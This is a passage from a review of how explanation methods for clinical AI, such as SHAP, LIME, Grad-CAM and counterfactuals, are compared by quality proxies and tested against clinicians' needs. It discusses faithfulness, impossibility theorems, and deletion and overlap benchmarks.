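# Choosing and Judging Explanations in Medical AI: Comparing Methods by Quality and Testing Them Against Clinicians' Needs

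## The two aims of evaluating explanations

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions or advice about a particular patient. For example, a program might use a hospital patient's vital signs and blood results to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who reads "70 percent" on the screen must decide whether to start treatment. The number alone gives her little to weigh against her own judgement, because it could rest on falling blood pressure or on something unrelated to the patient's illness. Developers can therefore show an explanation of why the model produced this score for this patient. In the United States, they also have a legal reason to do so. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other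 conditions, it is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The developer has to choose which explanation to show, such as a list of measurements with weights attached, a short rule, or a similar past patient. Even for the weighted list, there are several competing algorithms. The developer wants to know which candidate is best and whether doctors can use it. For example, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) examined whether 30 clinicians, 15 of them nurses, understood one kind of weighted list and what use they saw in it.

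*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020), a survey of the field for medical readers, distinguishes two aims of evaluating explanations. The first, method comparison, is to rank the available explanation methods, because many have a similar purpose and it is unclear which to prefer. The second, goal assessment, is to check whether an explanation achieves the objective set for it in a given application. Goal assessment can show that none of the methods is adequate, including the one ranked highest.

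### Why method comparison lacks a ground truth

A developer can score a tumour detector against biopsies, but most explanations have no comparable reference. According to Markus and colleagues, nobody knows the real inner workings of the model, so nobody has the true explanation to compare others with. The developer can print out every number inside a neural network, but has no account of what those numbers jointly do that is short enough for a person to read. If that account existed, the developer would show it to the doctor. Researchers therefore judge explanations by proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established proxies can rank the same two explanations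 in opposite order.

This difficulty arises with post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for a model that people cannot read directly. An interpretable model, such as a logistic regression with a few terms or a shallow decision tree, largely avoids it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", whereas a complex model has to be explained through a simpler approximation. Markus and colleagues describe a case in which reading an interpretable model exposed an error. Caruana and colleagues found that their model of pneumonia risk gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying, recognised this as a mistake and corrected it.

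A complex model sometimes predicts better than an interpretable one, and a hospital may not want to give up accuracy for readability. Markus and colleagues note that this trade-off does not always arise, and advise developers to build an interpretable alternative and compare the two before using a post-hoc explanation, which is by definition never completely faithful. But they acknowledge that a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that weights each word of the input. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

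### What the user sees, and what computes it

The most common form of post-hoc explanation is attribution, which gives each input feature or image region a score for its part in the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. On an image the scores become a heatmap. Three techniques for computing attributions dominate the medical examples that follow:

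- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change it brings, averaged over every possible order of adding them.
- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one case by switching parts of it off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results in which the copies closest to the original count most.
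- Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, measures how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on each pattern detector in the last layer of an image network that still keeps track of location, and adds up the detectors' maps with those weights to give a coarse heatmap.

These quantities differ, so SHAP and LIME can disagree about a patient without either containing a bug.

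A rule takes the form "if the glucose is above this value and the patient is over that age, the risk is high". Rules can be the model itself or a post-hoc imitation of a more complex model. To build an imitation, an algorithm learns a small set of rules, or a small decision tree, whose outputs match the complex model's as often as possible.

A counterfactual shows what change in the input would change the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict diabetes and generated statements such as this one: if your two-hour serum insulin level was 154.3, you would have a score of 0.51. Their algorithm searches for an invented patient who gets the target score and is as close as possible to the real one. It measures distance by dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically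 varies and adding up the results, which favours changing only one or two variables. The search treats the variables as independent and uses no causal model, so the statement is not evidence that a doctor should lower the patient's insulin.

Finally, the software can show similar cases, either a typical patient whom the model classifies well or the training cases that most influenced its output. Markus and colleagues put counterfactuals in the same class because both give the clinician a patient, real or invented, to compare with her own.

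### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert would expect. The two are easy to confuse when the model reaches its predictions roughly as a doctor would. The standard example of a model that does not involves chest X-rays.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 percent of the images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the image to show left and right, which looked different from site to site. A pneumonia model that can recognise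 the hospital has an easy way to score well, because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images counted as pneumonia, against 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a side marker on the X-ray. A heatmap that highlights the marker is faithful to the model, though it would look absurd to a radiologist. A heatmap that highlights the lower lung would look right to her but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found the first kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their COVID-19 models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and the heatmaps frequently highlighted side markers and image edges. To test whether the models relied on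 the markers, they swapped them between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The implausible heatmaps were accurate, and a developer who preferred more plausible ones would have hidden the fault.

Newer models still have this problem. *Mask of Truth* reports SHAP maps in which a model used pacemakers, as well as the heart, to predict an enlarged heart. *RoentMod* tested existing chest X-ray models, including large general-purpose ones, and found that adding one synthetic disease to a clean image also raised the predicted probability of other diseases.

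Even a heatmap that highlights the marker may be only partly faithful. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. A heatmap that highlights only the corner with the marker omits most of these regions. This is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

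They also argue that people should have no part in judging faithfulness. If a radiologist knew how the model worked, she would not need the explanation, so her approval can only measure plausibility. Measuring plausibility is legitimate as long as researchers label it correctly. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for heart tracings, scores the overlap between each attribution and the part of the tracing that diagnostic guidelines point to, and explicitly makes no claim about faithfulness. Prose explanations need the same care, perhaps more, because fluent text is easy to believe. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), which uses a language model to turn attributions into sentences, cites earlier work with a simple check that alters the inputs to see whether the stated reasons change along with the output.

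Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If two patients differ only by one heartbeat per minute and get the same score, a doctor would reasonably distrust a system that gave unrelated reasons for them. Some techniques can give different explanations even for the same patient data. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and although Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this noise, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated uncertainty in its explanations that users should not overlook. Instability is evidence against faithfulness, but stability does little to establish it, since a heatmap that always highlighted the lungs would be perfectly stable whatever the model did. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), on language models in clinical decision support, lists consistency among the misleading indicators of faithfulness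 and warns that unfaithful explanations in that setting may lead clinicians to misplace their trust.

An explanation is useful if it improves the user's performance of the intended task. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, gives the example of judging breast density on a mammogram, where an explanation has to direct attention to the dense tissue the radiologist must assess. A useful explanation need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, but they would know nothing about how it decides.

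### Properties of an explanation and reasons for wanting one

Markus and colleagues instead split explainability into interpretability, which concerns the human reader, and fidelity, which concerns the model, and then subdivide each.

| Property | Part of | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Interpretability | A single rationale, similar for similar cases |
| Parsimony | Interpretability | A compact form that is not too complex |
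| Completeness | Fidelity | Enough information to compute the model's output from the input |
| Soundness | Fidelity | Truthfulness to the model |

Soundness is close to faithfulness as defined above, and clarity includes stability. Plausibility and usefulness are absent from the table. Markus and colleagues say that usefulness depends on the user's expertise and preferences and on the reason for wanting an explanation, so an explanation could have all four properties and still help no one on the ward. The table is also hard to apply across forms of explanation. Attributions never satisfy completeness, because a list of scores does not let the reader work out what the model would do. For similar cases and counterfactuals, the survey found no established measure of either completeness or soundness. In 2020, developers therefore had no common scale for comparing the fidelity of a heatmap with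 that of a similar case.

The survey gives three reasons for wanting explanations in medicine. The first is to check properties of the model that accuracy figures do not measure, such as fairness or robustness. The doctor who looks for the marker in the heatmap is doing this, though an explanation cannot guarantee that the model is sound. The second is social interaction, because clinicians have to justify decisions to colleagues and patients, and European data protection law may entitle patients to an explanation. The third is discovery, where researchers study what a model has learned in the hope of finding, for example, a lead for a new drug.

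Of these reasons, Markus and colleagues propose that verification and discovery depend most on fidelity, and social interaction most on interpretability, since people adapt what they say to their listener anyway. They say this still needs testing. If they are right, the sepsis doctor may need two explanations of the same score, a faithful one while she decides whether to believe the score and a simple one when she talks to the family.

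### Three levels of evaluation

The usual framework for evaluating explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as sparsity, meaning how few features the explanation uses. This is cheap and repeatable, and it suits methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

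In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations. Or they might do forward simulation, in which they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Lay participants are easier to find than doctors and cost less, and a researcher can isolate one factor, such as time pressure.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts perform the real task or a shortened version of it. If the software is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

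The levels roughly match the two aims. Markus and colleagues want to compare methods with computed proxies, because the results of human studies depend on who takes part and because testing every revision on people would be slow and expensive. For goal assessment, they accept that experiments with end users give the strongest evidence, and they say that human evaluation should complement the proxies before anyone puts a system into use. Simple tasks with lay people fall in between. They can rank methods and show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether a doctor treats patients better with it. The match is only rough because an experiment with doctors can compare two techniques as well as test one.

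Doshi-Velez and Kim meant the levels of evaluation to be connected. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where one cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, researchers could work out which proxies predict success on which tasks. Each cell would require an experiment in a real application, so the table would take a lot of work to build. In the meantime, they consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, so a sparser explanation counts as better only if someone has already shown that sparsity helps the people who will read it.

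## When a quality ranking can serve a user's goal

Until someone runs those experiments, a developer who ranks methods by a proxy can only assume that the ranking means something to a doctor. A short argument suggests that this assumption can be correct. An explanation can only be best for some purpose, and that purpose determines how much each property counts. Once the developer names the purpose, she can weight the measured properties accordingly and add them up. If the weights are right, the method with the highest score also serves the user best, so method comparison and goal assessment agree.

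Different users need different explanations. For a diagnosis from an X-ray, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, expect a radiologist to want the visual features, other physicians to want the interpretation, and a developer to want the network's weights and activations. Some definitions now include the user's purpose. *Explainable AI* (2024), which questioned a panel about health AI in several rounds, chose "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) ties every explanation to an audience, a language and a purpose, and calls a model explainable only if some explanation is accurate, uses a language the audience understands, and meets the purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires provably correct information that measurably helps a member of the target group to understand. These last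 two definitions require accuracy, whereas a weighted score could let other properties make up for its absence.

The argument therefore conflates two claims. The strong claim is that, of any two explanations, the one with the higher quality score always helps the user more. The weak claim is that an explanation can't be useful if its quality is below some minimum. An explanation of a sepsis score that has nothing to do with the model seems unable to help a doctor decide whether to believe the score. This supports the weak claim, but it gives no reason to think that raising faithfulness from 0.8 to 0.9 would help her further.

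Suppose a hospital has ten candidate methods and enough money to test a few of them on doctors. If the weak claim holds and the hospital knows where the floor is, it can discard every method below the floor without losing a useful one. It doesn't need to assume anything about the order of the remaining methods, because the tests will show which ones help doctors most. If too many methods remain and the hospital tests only the top three, it also assumes that useful methods tend to score high. A developer who installs the top method without testing it on doctors relies on the strong claim, which only experiments with people can test.

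### Weights and floors in an invented example

In this example, three methods have made-up scores for faithfulness and brevity. An auditor looking for faults in the model gives faithfulness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1. A doctor at the bedside has only seconds to read the explanation, so she reverses the weights.

| Method | Faithfulness | Brevity | Audit score | Bedside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
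| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The weighted sums favor A for the auditor and C for the doctor, although the measurements are the same for both. C ranks first for the doctor because a weighted sum lets its perfect brevity offset its low faithfulness. But C is a poor choice for the doctor if an explanation with a faithfulness of 0.20 mostly misdescribes the model. If the hospital requires a faithfulness of at least 0.5, C is excluded and the doctor should choose B.

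B also ranks first without a floor if the weight on faithfulness is between 0.2 and 0.75. The developer can therefore make the right choice with only a rough idea of the weights, unless the purpose calls for an extreme weighting. The choice is more sensitive to the floor. A floor of 0.7 would eliminate B as well and leave the doctor with A, which she has no time to read.

Nobody has agreed on a minimum acceptable quality for explanation methods. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, searched fifteen surveys of the field for evaluation criteria and found no such threshold. They point out that a researcher can show that one method does better than another without knowing whether either is good enough. Such a comparison may be correct but of little practical use to a hospital that has to set a minimum score.

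### Asking people for the weights

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria for judging explanations, from 1 to 5, in each of several contexts, such as auditing a model or using it to support a decision. Each expert considered one of five applications, including medical diagnosis, while the crowd workers all considered an investment tool.

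The relative importance of the criteria varied with the context. For model auditing, participants rated faithfulness clearly highest, with a mean of 4.66, and completeness third, at 4.28. For decision support, they rated communicating the model's uncertainty highest (4.31), just ahead of openness about the explanation's own limits (4.24) and faithfulness (4.22). Completeness fell to 3.34. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding the whole system, which a person deciding a single case mostly doesn't need to do.

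Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between the five applications, but with about seven experts on each, they could easily have missed one. Their result is therefore too weak to show that doctors and investors want the same things.

They suggest scoring a technique on all 12 criteria, using the ratings as weights to compute a weighted sum for each context, and being wary of the technique where the sum is low. An explanation by similar cases, for example, might do well for decision support and badly for auditing, because it is easy to understand but neither stable nor complete.

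The ratings from Liao and colleagues can also be used in the invented example, with compactness standing in for brevity. Compactness got 2.84 for auditing and 3.09 for decision support. When the faithfulness and compactness ratings are rescaled to add up to 1, the weight on faithfulness is about 0.62 for auditing and 0.58 for decision support, and method B wins both times. Participants' stated priorities do change with the context, but much too little to alter the choice in this example. Compactness was also the lowest-rated criterion for decision support, which counts against the assumption that a busy user cares mainly about brevity. Comprehensibility, which participants rated separately, got 4.07. These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues advise caution with the numbers.

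### Faithful to which changes?

So far the example has treated faithfulness as a fixed number for each method. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that it depends on which changes to the input the user has in mind. They begin by proving that eight popular attribution techniques, including LIME and a common way of estimating SHAP values called KernelSHAP, all do the same kind of job. Each technique takes the complex model *f* and a patient *x*₀, and looks for the simple model *g* that comes closest to *f* on altered versions of that patient:

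*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from *Z*

Here *G* is a family of simple models, in practice linear ones, and ξ is a random alteration drawn from the distribution *Z*, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how far *f* and *g* disagree. The weights of *g*\* are the explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features off but differ in how much weight they give each combination. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features and averages the model's slope. Grad-CAM does not fit the framework.

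The choice of neighbourhood matters even for a simple model. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 for every extra heartbeat per minute, and the patient's heart rate is 100. SmoothGrad gives heart rate a score of 0.02, which is the effect of one more beat per minute. LIME and KernelSHAP, in the form Han and colleagues analyse, give it a score of 2, which is its whole contribution compared with a heart rate of zero. Both scores are correct, but they measure different quantities.

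For more complex models they prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the largest error that even the best simple model must make somewhere:

*d* = the minimum over *g* in *G* of the maximum over all inputs *x* of the loss between *f* and *g*

For any explanation that fits the model closely on its own neighbourhood, the theorem guarantees that there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least *d*. By the definition of *d*, no simple model can keep its error below *d* on every input, so the explanation must have an error of at least *d* on some input. Its worst error is therefore at least *d* on any neighbourhood that contains that input. If the model is itself simple enough to belong to *G*, then *d* is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

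The theorem alone is limited evidence of a practical problem, because the bad input might not resemble any real patient. The experiments are more persuasive. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features that each technique had ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. LIME, KernelSHAP and three similar techniques did best when the features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise was added, so the ranking depended on the choice of test.

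Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation until someone specifies the neighbourhood. In a hospital, the doctor's question should determine the neighbourhood. If she wants to know whether a slightly wrong blood pressure reading could have changed the score, the relevant alteration is small noise. If she wants to know how much a particular blood test contributed to the score, switching that feature off is closer to her question.

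### One attribution, two opposite models

Even after the doctor has specified the changes she cares about, she cannot use some popular techniques to find out what those changes would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution technique that has two properties. The first is completeness, which here means that the scores add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline data. Markus and colleagues use the word in a different sense. The second is linearity, which means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the patient's case. Many people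 consider techniques with these properties more reliable.

When a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Two models that predict sepsis from heart rate alone could both give a patient at 110 beats per minute a risk of 0.6, and both average 0.4 over all patients. Heart rate would then score 0.2 in each model, even if near 110 beats per minute one model's predicted risk rises with heart rate and the other's falls. A doctor who sees the 0.2 therefore cannot tell whether a slightly higher heart rate would raise or lower the predicted risk.

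The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range of interest. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it, which moderately large neural networks can do. The user then tries to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rises here" and "falls here", by any rule that looks only at the attribution. For every such rule,

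specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, sensitivity is its chance of being right when the second is true, and each is taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches the limit.

The proof extends the heart-rate example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on how the model behaves on the baseline data, some of which is far from the patient. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore fix the model's behaviour near the patient and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they choose. They build two models with the same attribution, one that rises near the patient and one that falls, so no rule based only on the attribution can distinguish them.

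This is a worst case, and a trained model may never look like the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation in two ways. First, they prove that for a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true local slope between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical, and used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

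This is a problem for the strong claim. The plain gradient lacks completeness, yet it gives perfect answers to questions about sufficiently small changes, while SHAP may do no better than chance. A ranking that rewarded completeness would wrongly place SHAP above the gradient for that task.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a cruder approach, which is to change the input many times and see what the model does. If the output cannot change faster than *L* times the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ, then *n* queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

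1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five queries of a single feature give a probability of about 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 for similar certainty. DeGrave and colleagues applied the same idea on a small scale when they tested the COVID-19 models by swapping side markers between X-rays, which worked because they already had a particular suspicion to test.

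Other theoretical work finds similar limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that scoring those features as a group can solve the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that an explanation can be faithful and stable but still trivial. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, beyond what the prediction alone does. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change. A developer could therefore make an explanation more useful without changing the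 technique, by disclosing such facts about the model or by guaranteeing that the explanation holds for a whole region around the patient's data.

### Building the score from the user's task

If general properties are such uncertain guides, a developer can try to measure performance on the task itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues for starting with a well-defined problem and formal criteria for solving it, and only then developing methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, turn a task into a score by training a simulated user, which is a second machine learning model that has to answer the questions a person would face. They do this in three steps:

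1. They generate examples. Each contains what a participant in a study would see, such as a case, the model's prediction and an explanation, together with the correct answer to the participant's question.
2. They train a separate simulated user for each explanation method to predict the answer from that material, much as a study might give people practice questions with feedback.
3. They test each simulated user on new examples. Its accuracy measures how much the material helps to answer this particular question.

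One of Chen and colleagues' tasks was to say whether the prediction would rise if a given feature increased. Another was to detect a fault in the training data, where someone had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. They also gave both tasks to crowd workers, 20 for each type of explanation. The table includes a GAM, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

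| Explanation | Effect of a feature: simulated user | Effect of a feature: people | Data fault: simulated user | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME is best for the first task, and SHAP and the GAM are best for the second. SHAP fails on the first task, as expected from the impossibility theorem. The argument for agreement works well here because a ranking based on the task identified the explanations that helped people do it.

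The simulated user's percentages do not carry over to people. It was almost perfect with LIME on the first task, while people averaged 69 percent and varied widely, apparently because some never learned how to use the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore trust only large gaps between methods, and they propose using simulated users to screen methods before a user study, not to replace it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also argues that simulated users cannot realistically replace people yet, because they lack human traits such as cognitive biases. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), simulated users reproduced an earlier fraud detection study's finding of no difference between three explanation methods. This is only mild support, since the comparison had limited statistical power.

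In both tasks in the table, the question was about the model, and the examples came from many different models, so an explanation could supply information that the case itself lacked. In clinical decisions, however, the doctor's question is usually about the patient. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can help real doctors only because they do not extract all the information in the data.

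Guo and colleagues therefore start by calculating how much anyone could gain. In their example, a biopsy that finds disease earns 1 point, an unnecessary biopsy earns 0, and doing no biopsy earns 0.5. They estimate from hospital records and chest X-rays that perfect use of the patient's data would add about 0.12 points to the score of someone who knew only how common the disease was, an improvement of roughly a quarter. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case each contained far less of that information on their own. They also added little to the decisions that a rule-based program inferred from radiologists' reports. No doctor took part, so the result concerns what the explanations could contribute. A doctor might still use one to notice something in the X-ray. But a hospital could do this calculation before recruiting anyone, and drop tasks where there is little to gain.

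### Cases where the argument fails

The weak claim fails if the user's goal is reassurance. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but no content. Markus and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by soothing users with empty explanations. Such explanations would achieve the developer's goal despite having no faithfulness.

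An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful to the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps over the text raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). People were poor at this task on their own, so any highlighting may have helped by making them more willing to follow the model. A minimum faithfulness requirement would have excluded the random heatmaps, even though they worked nearly as well as LIME.

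One reply is to define the goal more strictly. Löfström and colleagues recommend measuring appropriate trust, meaning how well users tell the model's correct predictions from its errors and act accordingly. Random highlighting cannot help with that, because it is unrelated to whether the model is right. But Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would pass this test and is just as unfaithful. The weak claim is safest when the floor applies to information about the user's task, which is what a test with a simulated user measures. For an auditor, that information is about how the model works, so a faithfulness floor makes sense. A hospital may also insist on a faithfulness floor for patients because it believes it should not comfort them with fictions, but that is an ethical requirement and does not depend on whether the fictions would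 comfort them.

The user's goal may also change over time. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, completeness scored 3.45 when users were first learning what a system could do and 4.28 when they were auditing it. One participant thought that leaving out details might even help newcomers. Markus and colleagues add that once a model has been shown to work well, the drawbacks of explanations may outweigh their benefits. A ranking that was right when a hospital bought the software could therefore be wrong a year later, even if the model, the methods and their scores were the same. The developer would have to repeat the weighting for each stage of use or let the doctor switch between explanations.

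Finally, a perfectly faithful explanation can be unreadable, as a printout of every number in a neural network would be, so the strong claim cannot hold for faithfulness alone. Adding brevity to the score helps, but a large enough weight on faithfulness would still rank the printout first. Excluding it requires a second minimum, for readability. The same conflict arises in the no-free-lunch theorem. Han and colleagues could eliminate the unavoidable error *d* by enlarging the family of simple models until it included the neural network, but the explanation would then be the network itself. They restrict the family to models that people can interpret, and say that user studies are needed to determine which models those are.

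## Computational comparisons of explanation methods

Researchers can rank explanation methods without testing them on users if they have a trained model, a set of cases and a rule for scoring each explanation. Until recently, few medical papers did this. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a count of 490 deep-learning radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, of which 179 included explanations and only one formally measured their quality. Researchers now commonly use deletion, overlap, stability and randomisation tests.

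### Deleting the most important features

A deletion test assumes that removing the features that matter most to a model should change its output most. Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient a risk of 0.90. Replacing her lactate with the average patient's value lowers the risk by 0.40, replacing her heart rate lowers it by 0.20, and replacing her temperature lowers it by 0.10. The effects are additive. Method A ranks the three features in that order, and method B ranks them in reverse. The tester replaces the features one at a time in each method's order and records the risk after each replacement.

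| Features replaced | Risk in method A's order | Risk in method B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| First two | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The score is the average drop over the *K* steps:

score = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₖ)]

where *f*(*x*) is the original output and *f*(*x*ₖ) is the output after *k* replacements. Method A scores 0.57 and method B scores 0.37, so A is more faithful by this measure. For images, researchers replace pixels and call the score the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. An insertion test works the other way round, starting from a blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first.

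The test works poorly when features are redundant. If the model predicts 0.90 whenever either lactate or blood pressure is abnormal, and both are, replacing lactate alone doesn't change the prediction. An explanation that correctly ranks lactate first then scores no better for doing so. X-rays can have the same redundancy. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital it came from.

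Replacement also creates inputs that no patient would produce. A network trained only on ordinary lung images may change its output because a grey square is unfamiliar, even if the tissue it hides is unimportant. The choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores best, as happened when Han and colleagues set features to zero in one test and added noise in another.

An easy safeguard is to include a random explanation in the comparison. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 comparison, did this in an insertion test on brain tumour scans. On the model's predicted probability, the random ranking scored 0.705, while the best real method, ScoreCAM, scored 0.579. On accuracy, ScoreCAM came first. The paper suggests that the random mask may have kept critical regions by chance, but this seems unlikely for an average over more than 1,300 images.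 A likelier reason is that scattered pixels restore a rough outline of the whole scan, which helps the model whether or not those pixels are important. On chest X-rays, the random ranking came third on the probability measure and ScoreCAM came last.

### Overlap with experts' outlines

An overlap test compares a heatmap with an outline drawn by an expert. Because a heatmap shades gradually, the tester first applies a threshold to turn it into a region. The usual score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels, the heatmap region covers 200, and 80 pixels are in both, the IoU is 80/220, or 0.36. A less strict score, the hit rate, is how often the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline.

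*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) used both scores to test seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 26.6 percent worse than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent worse. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM had a better IoU than the second group.

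The same heatmap can do poorly on one score and well on the other. One heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an IoU of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit, because its brightest point was in the right place. The hit rate better suits a doctor who only needs to know where to look, but a hit is of little use for measuring the size of the abnormality.

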